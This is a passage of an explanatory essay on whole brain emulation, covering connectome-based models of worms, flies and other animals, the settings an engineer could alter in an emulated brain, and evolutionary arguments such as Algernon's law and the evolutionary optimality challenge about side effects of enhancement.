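# Enhancing emulated brains: the technical routes and what evolution suggests about their side effects

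## What a brain emulation is and what could be changed in it

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap for making one. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, so any claim about how a human emulation would behave is an inference from animals, people and much smaller models.

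*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation need only match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would contain the memory trace, or would report that there was none.

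The distinction matters for enhancement because an engineer can adjust only the parts that a model contains. A program that imitates a person's speech has no dopamine level to raise, and neither would the "digital twin" that Stanford University announced in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The result will not be an emulation of anyone, because the imaging records the combined activity of large groups of cells and the training data come from many people.

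### The parts of a brain

The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron adds up the signals from other neurons, and when the total passes a threshold it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it releases a chemical that pushes the next neuron towards firing or away from it. The strength of a synapse is the size of that push. Much of what a person knows and remembers seems to be stored in the pattern of these strengths.

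The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does most of the learning behind perception, planning and reasoning. Deeper structures compute drives and rewards. The hypothalamus, for instance, monitors the body's state and generates hunger and thirst, and dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal whether an outcome was better or worse than expected.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. Examples include dopamine and noradrenaline, which rises with alertness and stress. Neuromodulators can also alter plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change with experience. Some of these changes fade within seconds, but learning alters synapses for hours or years. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and prune old ones.

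### Scanning a brain and finding its equations

To make an emulation, researchers would have to scan the structure of a particular brain and find the equations that describe how its parts respond and change. They would need the equations to simulate the brain's activity and the scan to make the simulation match that individual's brain.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and all their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping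 one human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

Electron microscopes also reveal shape much better than chemistry. They show that a synapse exists and how big it is, but reveal little about which receptor molecules it has, and those molecules help determine how the cell responds. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, may fill some of this gap because it keeps molecular labels in place. Shape also gives some information about function. One experiment on mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

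The simplest common equation for a neuron's response is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which tracks a single quantity, the voltage u across the cell's membrane:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to its resting value, u_rest. When u reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. More detailed equations model the separate channels through which sodium and potassium cross the membrane, or divide the cell into compartments so that its branches can behave differently from its body. We don't yet know how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs, and only experiments can tell us.

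All of this concerns how a neuron responds at one moment. Update rules govern how neurons and connections change over time. A standard example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. When the sending neuron fires a short interval Δt before the receiving one, the synapse between them strengthens by

Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt / τ₊)

and when it fires just afterwards, the synapse weakens by a similar formula with its own constants. The effect dies away over some tens of milliseconds. The constant A₊ works as a learning rate: double it, and each well-timed pair of spikes leaves twice the mark. In this plain form the rule fails to capture what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies, and modellers have proposed several more complicated replacements.

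Update rules are the harder half of the problem. Researchers would like to observe every synapse in a brain before and after a day's experience, along with the molecules that changed them, but the methods that show this much detail destroy the tissue the first time they are used. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but they may behave in ways that a living brain never does. The molecular details probably matter a good deal. For example, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can impair the formation of new memories in a person who still talks and reasons. An emulation with a comparable error in its update rules might appear to work correctly for the first hour but develop problems over a month.

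### Where the field stands

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome, pieced together from several animals, in 1986. No one has yet fully emulated it, mostly because there is too little data. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for some minutes at a time. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, represents 136 of the neurons in fine detail and links them to a simulated body, which crawls in a realistic zigzag but does not learn. Another difficulty is that neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. When one team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses of the others, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring alone because of this release.

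Work on the fruit fly has gone further. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with more than 127,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. They took the wiring from a connectome and fitted one free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model matched 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions, chiefly about feeding and grooming. It includes about nine tenths of the fly's neurons, just enough to meet that group's threshold for a "whole brain" model. But they also use plasticity and neuromodulation to distinguish an emulation from a simulation, and the fly model is weak on both. Its neurons stay silent until a simulated stimulus reaches them.

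In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention by giving this model a virtual body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the program exchanges signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust or sugar activates the matching sensory neurons, activity spreads through the brain model, and the program reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. Separately trained controllers turn those readings into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects, for example, turning speed, and they list plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as "largely missing".

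Other neuroscientists questioned how much of the walking came from the fly's brain. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm connectome to a fly body and trained the combination to walk, as described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the animal does, because the training that connects brain to body can produce it. Anyone judging an enhanced emulation by its behaviour would face the same problem.

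The maps have improved since. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The team's preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map the largest of any brain to date. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Including the nerve cord is useful because it helps turn the brain's commands into movement, which Eon had to leave to its artificial controllers.

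Zebrafish larvae have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can film activity across most of the brain. One dataset covers two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, but at roughly one frame per second, which is far too slow to catch individual spikes. As of September 2025, several whole larval brains had been imaged, and people were still correcting the tracing of the neurons. The mouse brain is much larger, with about 70 million neurons. The largest piece of it that had been densely mapped at that time was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and models cover only certain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons.

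The number of neurons in a model is a poor measure of progress. A group at Fudan University in China has run a model with 86 billion neurons, the full human number. But Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. Schons argues that a real emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, hormones and other modulatory systems, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has them all. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Those are the hopes of people who work on the problem, and the shorter estimate depends on solving plasticity in small animals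 soon.

For now, most models keep their long-term connection strengths frozen. Whatever happens to the virtual fly, its synapses are the same afterwards.

### What an engineer could change

With a working human emulation, an engineer could alter quantities that are out of reach in a living head, or that doctors can influence only crudely with drugs and electrodes. The main settings are these:

| Setting | What the engineer would do | Where update rules come in |
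|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Compute more simulated seconds in each real second | The same thoughts occur sooner, and so do any errors in learning |
| Number of neurons | Add simulated cells, for example to the cortex, and connect them to the existing ones | New cells contribute little until learning gives them a function |
| Connection strengths | Strengthen or weaken chosen synapses, or a whole pathway | Plasticity goes on altering the edited synapses |
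| Neuromodulator levels | Raise or lower a simulated chemical, everywhere or in one region | Modulators affect learning as well as immediate responses |
| Learning rates | Increase constants such as A₊, or loosen synapses that have become stable | The edit is to the update rules themselves |
| Inputs and outputs | Feed in signals from software or new sensors, and read signals out | The brain has to learn what the new signals mean |

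Only the change of speed makes much sense in a frozen emulation, and even that would bring little benefit, because a mind that forms no lasting memories cannot finish a long piece of work. Most of the other changes rely on the brain adapting to them. Wrong update rules would also make the unedited emulation an unreliable baseline. If it already drifts away from the original person over several weeks, a change in character after an enhancement might come from the enhancement, the faulty rules, or both.

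The complete state of an emulation at a given moment is a set of stored numbers, so an operator could save it, run an altered copy beside an unaltered one, and return to the saved version if the alteration turned out badly. A patient who takes a drug or has an operation has no unaltered copy for comparison and may be unable to reverse the effects.

An enhancement is a change that lifts a mental function above its normal healthy range, or adds a function that people do not have. Giving a healthy person twice the usual memory would count, but restoring a failing memory to normal would be treatment. Extra speed also counts if it lets a mind do more in an hour of outside time than any healthy person could. An enhancement need not be good overall. A change that let an emulation learn a language in a week but made it lose interest in other people would still be an enhancement.

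On one view, natural selection has already tuned the simple settings of the human brain, so an easy gain in one ability will probably harm some other function that tests of that ability don't measure. On the opposing view, running a brain on a computer removes many of the limits under which it evolved, and a scaled-up human brain would be a comparatively safe route to greater intelligence because it would start with human motives.

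## Why evolution's tuning is a reason to expect side effects

Genes already control most of the settings an engineer would want to change in an emulation. Mutations can alter how many neurons the cortex produces, how many receptors of a given type a synapse has, or how easily connections change with experience. If increasing any of these made people cleverer without drawbacks, the mutations that increase it should have spread long ago. People who expect enhancements to have side effects often start from this argument.

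### From Algernon's law to the optimality challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in *Algernon's Law* (1996): "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The disadvantage is in fitness, the expected number of surviving descendants. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for a short time.

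Yudkowsky reasoned that the human brain had recently grown a great deal and now sat at a local optimum, a state that any small change makes worse. A simple mutation that gave a huge gain in intelligence would already have spread unless it also did some harm. Yudkowsky compared this to Murphy's law in engineering, an obstacle that a project can get around, but only deliberately.

The following May, a mailing list for futurists took up the idea while discussing drugs that improve thinking. Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of the emulation roadmap, doubted that any such drug could have only good effects. Yudkowsky joined the discussion with *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), which listed ways greater intelligence could lower fitness. It might turn others against the more intelligent person, or make that person lose interest in having children. It might also run into a physical limit,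 such as the energy neurons use. Yudkowsky thought the main problem was that a stronger ability might take resources from other abilities.

Such a transfer could do more harm than good. Suppose a mind plans by searching a tree of possible actions, with two options at each step. To look ten steps ahead, it must examine about 1,000 sequences. Doubling its resources lets it look 11 steps ahead, a gain of 10 per cent. If those resources come from another ability, that ability may lose everything it had. Real brains may not search this way, but many abilities probably have diminishing returns.

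In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the idea into a question that applies to any enhancement, whether of memory, mood or the immune system. They called it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if this change would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved it? A revised version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), changed "enhancement" to "beneficial enhancement", which matters because some enhancements, such as a sweat gland that produces more sweat than normal, may benefit nobody.

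Bostrom and colleagues imagine evolution as a perfect engineer, though neither version assumes that it is one. They do this to find where the comparison fails, because people might do better there.

### Three kinds of answer

A proposal can meet the challenge if conditions have changed since the trait evolved. Bostrom and colleagues call this an altered tradeoff. Hunter-gatherers who concentrated too hard to notice a predator might not have survived, but many people now earn a living by reading for hours. A drug that increases concentration could be useful today, even if it makes people less aware of their surroundings.

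Evolutionary incapacity covers improvements that natural selection could not reach, or has not reached yet. No organism can make a silicon chip, which explains why brains don't contain them. But Bostrom and colleagues add that evolution must have been unable to produce the trait itself, not just unable to use the engineer's method. This condition matters for emulations because an engineer could double the simulated receptors in a brain region by editing a number. Mutations could have had the same effect, so we would still need to explain why the change didn't evolve.

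Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum. The human appendix is prone to dangerous infections, yet a smaller one seems to become infected more easily. If so, selection cannot gradually shrink the appendix away, although a surgeon can remove it in one step.

Sometimes evolution has not had enough time to spread an improvement. Humans typically lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy. Selection has favoured those who keep it since people began to drink more milk 5,000 to 10,000 years ago, but only about 35 per cent of adults do. It is therefore easy to explain why evolution has not already given everyone the benefit of a pill that supplies the missing enzyme.

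Bostrom and colleagues give a figure for how slow this process can be. A gene that adds 0.1 per cent to fitness needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 per cent of a population to 50 per cent. Each generation multiplies the ratio of the new gene to its rival by 1.001, and the ratio has to grow from 1 in 9,999 to 1 in 1. The number of generations is therefore

ln(9,999) / 0.001 ≈ 9,210

At 25 years a generation, that is about 230,000 years, most of our species' existence. Bostrom and colleagues describe the gene as recessive, meaning it has an effect only in people with two copies, but the figure applies to a gene whose effect adds up with each copy. A recessive gene would need about 10 million generations, because at first almost nobody has two copies.

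The remaining answer is value discordance, which means that what we want differs from what selection favours. Contraception, for example, lets people switch off their fertility at will. Many are glad to have that ability, but we would not expect it to have evolved.

### Costs and benefits at the evolved setting

A little calculus shows how a brain can be well tuned and still have room for improvement. Let x be some setting, such as the number of neurons in a region. B(x) is what it contributes to fitness and C(x) is what it costs, in the same units. Selection pushes x towards the value x* at which B(x) − C(x) is largest. There, a little more x brings exactly as much extra benefit as extra cost:

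B′(x*) = C′(x*)

The primes stand for rates of change. If increasing x still adds downsides, C′ is above zero, so B′ must be above zero too. The benefit is therefore still rising at the evolved setting.

The benefit from Yudkowsky's search tree grows with the logarithm of its size, so take B = a ln x, and let the cost be C = cx. Setting the two rates equal gives

a/x* = c, and so x* = a/c

If c falls to a tenth of its old value, the best setting rises tenfold, from a/c to 10a/c. The benefit goes up by a ln 10, or about 2.3a. The total loss of fitness to set against that benefit stays at a, because there are ten times as many units and each causes a tenth of the loss. With c unchanged, the same tenfold increase would still add 2.3a of benefit, but it would also add 9a of loss. Small changes do much less damage. With c unchanged, a 10 per cent increase adds 0.095a of benefit and 0.1a of loss,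 so it lowers fitness by only about 0.005a.

For an emulation, how far the best setting rises depends on what c consists of. Some biological burdens, such as the need for food and the difficulty of giving birth to a child with a large head, disappear or shrink on a computer, but harm to other mental functions remains. Suppose that energy makes up half of c and harm to other functions the other half. Cutting the energy part to a tenth lowers c by only 45 per cent and raises the best setting by a factor of 1.8, and removing that part entirely would only double the best setting.

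Abundant energy helps even less when the benefit itself has a peak. Suppose the benefit is B = b − k(x − m)², which is highest at x = m. With the same energy penalty cx, selection settles at m − c/(2k), just below the peak if c is small. Removing the penalty raises the best setting only to m, because going higher makes the ability worse even with unlimited energy.

Psychologists make a similar distinction when they explain why drugs for attention and memory often disappoint. Some tradeoffs are between tasks, so improving one ability worsens another. Suppose two abilities share a resource, each grows with the square root of its share, and fitness depends on their sum. An equal split then maximizes fitness. Giving one ability 70 per cent of the resource improves it by 18 per cent and worsens the other by 23 per cent. A test of only the favoured ability would show a clear success. The decline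 in the other would be a hidden side effect, meaning harm to a function that the test does not measure.

Other tradeoffs are within a task. Take a person who looks for words in a grid of letters and finds most of them early on. F(t) is the share of the words found after t minutes, and it takes T minutes to get a new grid. The person's overall rate of success is F(t)/(t + T), which is highest when

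F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T)

At that moment the current grid yields words only as fast as the person's average, so it is time to move on. With F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and a five-minute wait for each new grid, the best time to stay is about 2.9 minutes. Staying for ten minutes lowers the average rate of finding words by more than a third. So a drug that makes people persist longer could help someone who tends to give up after one minute and harm someone who already leaves at three. Changed circumstances can move this kind of peak too. If a new grid takes 20 minutes to arrive, the best time to stay rises to 4.6 minutes.

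An engineer can compensate for a tradeoff between tasks by adding resources, as long as the abilities were competing for those resources. When the tradeoff is within a single task, adding resources doesn't help, and the engineer has to find the setting at which performance peaks.

### What counts as a simple change

Algernon's law depends heavily on the word "simple", and its wording has varied. Yudkowsky's *Sites* (1996), which announced the original page, applied the law to any "simple enhancement of the human mind", without the word "major". By 2002, in a message headed *Re: improvement via evolution*, he had added "probably".

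Critics objected early on that evolution had missed many useful designs. In a reply also headed *Algernon's Law*, John K. Clark (1996) pointed out that nature never produced the wheel. The computer scientist Hal Finney (2002) argued that evolution had had little time to improve human intelligence, which began to diverge from that of other apes about a million years, or perhaps 50,000 generations, ago. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many generations in about six years. Finney thought some straightforward improvements could easily have gone untried.

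One way to define a "simple" change is by how often mutations would have produced it. According to the 2023 review *The evolution of personality disorders*, each person inherits around 70 new mutations. Geneticists often put the long-term breeding population of our ancestors at around 10,000. With 10,000 births in each of Finney's 50,000 generations, about 35 billion mutations would have arisen. About 9 billion different single-letter changes to the genome are possible, so each would have occurred about four times.

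Most new mutations, even helpful ones, die out by chance. By a standard approximation, a new mutation's chance of surviving is twice its fitness advantage, so one that adds 1 per cent to fitness has a 2 per cent chance. If such a mutation arose four times, all four copies would die out more than nine times in ten. But if any of a hundred different mutations could raise the amount of some receptor, and each arose about four times, there would have been about 400 copies, and about eight of them should have survived.

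This rough calculation suggests that the argument is strong for settings that can be adjusted gradually, such as the number of cells, the level of a neuromodulator or the rate of learning. Selection has probably explored these, because many mutations can change them slightly. It may well have missed improvements that need one particular mutation, and it almost certainly missed some that need several at once. No mutation could speed up every process in the brain by the same factor, so the argument has little force against running an emulation faster.

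### Why intelligence still varies

Steady selection on a trait should remove the genetic differences behind it, because the better variants spread and the others disappear. Yet family studies attribute 50 to 80 per cent of the differences in people's intelligence to genes. In *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018) call this a paradox. So much remaining variation may mean that selection never tuned intelligence very well.

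Mutation load is one explanation. Harmful mutations keep arising, and selection removes them only gradually. If a gene mutates at rate μ and each faulty copy lowers fitness by a fraction s, the faulty version settles at a frequency of about μ/s. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a fitness reduction of 1 per cent, that frequency is 1 in 1,000. Faulty copies of any single gene are therefore rare, but thousands of genes affect the brain. If 10,000 genes behaved like this one, people would carry about 20 faulty copies on average, and some would carry many more than others.

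Hill and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 20,000 people, most of them from Scottish families. Ordinary genetic tests read common variants and miss most of the rare ones. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, including the rare variants, so comparing them shows how much the tests miss. Common variants accounted for about 23 per cent of the differences in intelligence, and the variants the tests missed for another 31 per cent. A separate analysis of unrelated people, which included more of the rare variants, gave a total of about 50 per cent.

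A large contribution from rare variants fits mutation load but does not prove it. Selection for a middling level of a trait would also keep variants rare if they changed the trait greatly in either direction. If mutation load is the explanation, most rare variants should lower intelligence.

*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. In data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, people with variants that disable a gene tended to score lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The deficit was larger for genes that selection had protected more strongly. Children with more damaging rare variants also had lower IQs, although the link weakened with age. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014) had found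 no such link in childhood or old age. Still, by one estimate that Malawsky and colleagues cite, rare variants in protein-coding DNA explain only about 1 per cent of the differences between adults. Most of the rare variation that Hill and colleagues inferred must lie elsewhere, and nobody can yet be sure whether it raises or lowers intelligence.

If mutation load is the main explanation, then clever people mostly have fewer small genetic faults, and their ability need not come with a disadvantage elsewhere. The review *Evolutionary and differential psychology* makes this case, and finds very few tradeoffs that would stop higher ability from being an advantage. Repairing small faults meets the optimality challenge, because selection cannot remove them as fast as they arise. Repair would be difficult in an emulation, because the faults would have affected how the brain grew and an engineer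 would have to correct the resulting wiring. It would also only bring the brain up to the level of a person without those faults. Mutation load gives no reason to think that an engineer could push a setting beyond that level without side effects.

Weak selection would also preserve variation. In the example above, a setting 10 per cent too high lowered fitness by only 0.005a, so selection would barely act on differences between people near the optimum. Modest enhancements therefore look less dangerous, since small departures from the optimum in either direction reduce fitness only slightly, but this reasoning does not extend to a tenfold increase.

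There is also good evidence that evolution had not finished this tuning. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) covers 15,836 people and finds strong selection on many hundreds of gene variants during the last 10,000 years. Variants that predict better cognitive performance today became more common. Nobody knows what these variants did for people in the past, because researchers measured their effects in industrial societies. But a population that was still changing this quickly was probably not optimally adapted to its surroundings.

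Some parts of the genome may have been closer to an optimum than others. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* uses DNA from 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, the oldest of whom lived almost 19,000 years ago. A genetic score for general cognition rose over that period, while a score for language-linked variants in a set of fast-evolving regions stayed flat. Stabilising selection, which favours a middle value over both extremes, could have kept that score flat, but so could an absence of selection on those variants.

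These findings weaken the claim that human intelligence as a whole is at an optimum. They are much weaker evidence that any particular setting could be raised sharply without harm. Intelligence depends on thousands of genes, and most of the differences between people come from their small effects. A large change to one setting would take a brain well outside the range of those differences.

### Harm to genes and harm to people

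Michael Bowling, whom Yudkowsky quoted in the 1997 message, objected that greater intelligence could be bad for a person's genes without being bad for the person. He was right, and Yudkowsky had already written that what benefits our genes does not necessarily benefit us. On its own, the evolutionary argument implies only that an enhancement would have led to fewer surviving descendants in the conditions under which we evolved, and emulations do not have biological children.

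We can infer harm from lower fitness only if we assume that what lowered fitness was also bad for the person. It often was. Bostrom and colleagues point out that health and good eyesight benefit both our genes and ourselves. But sometimes we would welcome the effect that lowered fitness. A drug that made people more compassionate might have lowered fitness because its users spared their enemies, and many of us would consider that mercy a benefit.

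The difficult case is an enhancement whose drawback nobody can identify. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a pill that improves long-term memory. If no other answer to the challenge applies, the pill should have some effect that lowers fitness. That effect might be trivial, but it could be a serious illness that appears years later, or a slow decline in some ability that nobody thinks to test. They treat the lack of an explanation as a "warning flag".

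Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking evolution's chains*, reject this reasoning. They argue that Bostrom and Sandberg overestimate how well selection designs things. They also argue that a trait's evolutionary history is an indirect and sometimes misleading guide to the effects of changing that trait, and that we should look instead at the causes and effects involved in an organism's development.

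Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution would only produce false alarms, so an enhancement that passes their test anyway should inspire more confidence. This answer is fair but limited, because an enhancement passes only if somebody has a believable explanation of why we did not evolve it, and such explanations are easy to invent. The two sides are closer on causes and effects than they seem, since Bostrom and colleagues accept that nobody would need their test if we fully understood the mechanisms involved.

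They also say it may be reasonable to go ahead without an evolutionary explanation if people have used a treatment many times without trouble, or if it has worked in a closely related animal. When there is no such evidence and no explanation, they advise great caution and watching carefully for subtle side effects. They see strong grounds to expect failure only when we understand the evolutionary history fairly well and none of the three answers fits.

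So anyone who proposes an enhancement has the burden of proof, and how much proof they need depends on the change. Bostrom and colleagues wrote about present and near-future medicine, and they expect more advanced technology to make it easier to improve on evolution's work. A human emulation would be advanced technology, but its makers might have copied a brain without understanding it much better than we do now.

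Suppose researchers wanted to double the learning rate, A₊, throughout an emulated cortex. They would have to explain why mutations with a similar effect have not spread. If the main drawback of faster learning is that it uses more energy, running the brain on a computer solves the problem. If the drawback is that new memories overwrite old ones, the emulation would have the same problem, and the researchers should test its old memories before they trust the improvement in learning.

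## Which limits on biological brains disappear on a computer

A body has to feed a brain, cool it and fit it inside a skull. These physical limits come from the brain's material and the animal that carries it. Computational limits come from the way a brain stores and combines information, so they apply to any machine that runs the same network. An engineer can raise a setting in an emulated brain more safely if only a physical limit kept it low in the biological brain, but often both kinds of limit did.

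### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, worked out what this means in feeding time. They put the cost of the brain at 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, and the cost of a body of M kilograms at 70M^0.75. From the feeding habits of 11 primate species, they estimated that an hour of eating raw food supplies about 25.4M^0.526 kilocalories. An animal with N billion neurons must therefore eat for

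H = (70M^0.75 + 6N) / (25.4M^0.526)

hours a day. For a person of 60 kilograms with 86 billion neurons, that is about 9.3 hours. Gorillas average nearly 8 hours and occasionally reach 10. With twice as many neurons, the same person would need 11.6 hours. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food yield more energy.

The evidence that neurons use a lot of energy is strong, but the link to feeding time is less secure. The anthropologist Karin Isler told National Geographic that the argument relies mainly on the gorilla, which eats a lot of leaves. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* reruns the model assuming that body size does not affect how much an hour of foraging yields, and concludes that brains could have grown without cooking.

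Energy also limits how active neurons can be. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites an estimate that the cortex can sustain an average of only about seven spikes a second across its axons, the output fibres of its neurons. Faster signals also use more energy. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014), doubling the speed of a signal in an axon without a fatty sheath requires an axon four times as thick, which would raise the energy use of the surrounding tissue about fourfold.

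The operator of an emulation could buy more power, so energy use is no longer a reason against adding neurons. Extra power does not make higher firing rates safe, because the rest of the network has adapted to the existing rates.

### Birth, skull and heat

Human babies are born with brains less than 30 per cent of adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for chimpanzees. The traditional explanation, called the obstetrical dilemma, is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, so babies must be born before their heads grow too large.

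Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, disputed this. They calculated that a baby born with 40 per cent of its adult brain size would need a birth canal about 3 centimetres wider, which some women already have. Tests on 15 men and women also suggested that wider hips do not make walking less efficient. They proposed instead that the mother's metabolism sets the time of birth. Her metabolic rate seemed to be limited to about 2.1 times its resting level, and another month of pregnancy would probably exceed that.

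The ceiling of 2.1 came from a single study of 12 British women. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) combined 12 studies covering 303 women, and in four of those studies the average rate passed 2.1 by the 36th week. It also calculated that a baby would have to weigh about 4.9 kilograms at birth for its needs to exceed the ceiling. So the metabolic account looks weak as a full explanation. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* argues that the pelvis is one of several influences, but accepts that human pregnancy is not unusually short.

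Emulations aren't born, so both limits on the size of the newborn brain disappear. But the brain more than triples in size after birth, so the absence of these limits is only weak evidence that a larger adult brain would work better.

The skull limits the brain's volume, so its parts compete for space. Karbowski points out that supplying more energy to synapses takes more blood vessels or supporting cells, which leave less room for synapses. Folding fits much more cortex into the same volume. Hofman calculates that a mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have about 480 square centimetres of cortex, while a human brain has about 2,000. Simulated neurons take up computer memory rather than space in a skull, so they do not crowd each other out in this way.

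There is little evidence that heat has kept the human brain at its present size. Blood carries away the roughly 15 watts of heat the brain produces. Hofman argues that neither heat nor energy supply would limit the brain until it was at least ten times larger, because the circulation could evolve to match. He means the delivery of energy to the brain, so his claim is compatible with the feeding-time argument, which is about finding food. *Thermal Regulation of the Brain* describes a stronger role for heat, because even small changes in temperature affect ion currents, synapses and the speed of signals. In an emulation, temperature is a number in the equations, so the simulated tissue does not warm up with the computer, although the computer itself still needs cooling.

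### Distance between neurons

Grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections of neurons. White matter consists mostly of long axons, many wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up their signals. Hofman reports that white matter makes up 9 per cent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 per cent in humans. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski (2000) found that across mammals, white matter volume grows roughly as the 1.23 power of grey matter volume. A brain with twice as much grey matter therefore has about 2.3 times as much white matter.

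*White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* disputes that one scaling law for white and grey matter fits all mammals. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* also finds that white matter outgrows grey across 14 primate species, so the trend looks solid within primates. Hofman extends it to argue that a brain built on the human plan would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its present size. This figure is speculative because no primate has a brain close to that size.

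Larger brains also have longer delays. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, give a simple model of why. Suppose that each of N neurons sends one axon of diameter D across a brain of width L. The axons take up a volume of about ND²L, and the brain's volume is about L³, so L is about D√N. The speed of a signal in a myelinated axon is proportional to its diameter, with a constant B. The time to cross the brain is

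T = L/(BD) ≈ √N/B

Signal delay does not depend on axon diameter, because thicker axons carry signals faster but make the brain larger in the same proportion. Wen and Chklovskii estimate a delay of 0.6 milliseconds for the mouse cortex and 20 milliseconds for the human cortex, though their method is accurate only to within a factor of about ten. Four times as many neurons would double the delay. If every neuron had to be able to connect with every other, signals in a human cortex would take seconds.

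An engineer could enlarge an emulated cortex without lengthening any simulated delay, because each delay is a stored number. Signals between computer chips also take time, which affects how fast the machine can run but doesn't change the simulated delays.

### Childhood

A child's brain uses a large share of the body's energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at about 87 per cent of resting use in newborns and 44 per cent at age five. Bostrom and colleagues give 60 per cent for newborns, so the newborn figure is uncertain. The brain's energy use peaks at around age four or five, when synapses are also densest, according to *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends*. In *A model for brain life history evolution*, this energy use slows the growth of the rest of the body.

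More time to mature might have allowed our ancestors to grow larger brains, but Bostrom and colleagues note that delaying maturity was much riskier then than it is now. An emulation needs no food, doesn't face those dangers and doesn't have to spend years growing physically. An engineer could add a million simulated neurons instantly, but could not instantly add the learning that also takes up much of childhood.

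### Limits that remain

The cortex has to balance excitation, which makes neurons fire, against inhibition, which restrains them. Karbowski reports that 80 to 90 per cent of cortical synapses are excitatory in mammals with brains of very different sizes, which suggests that the ratio matters. A simple model shows how narrow the safe range can be. Let r be the activity of a network, I its input, and w_E and w_I the strengths of excitation and inhibition within it. Then

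r = I + (w_E − w_I)r, so r = I / (1 − w_E + w_I)

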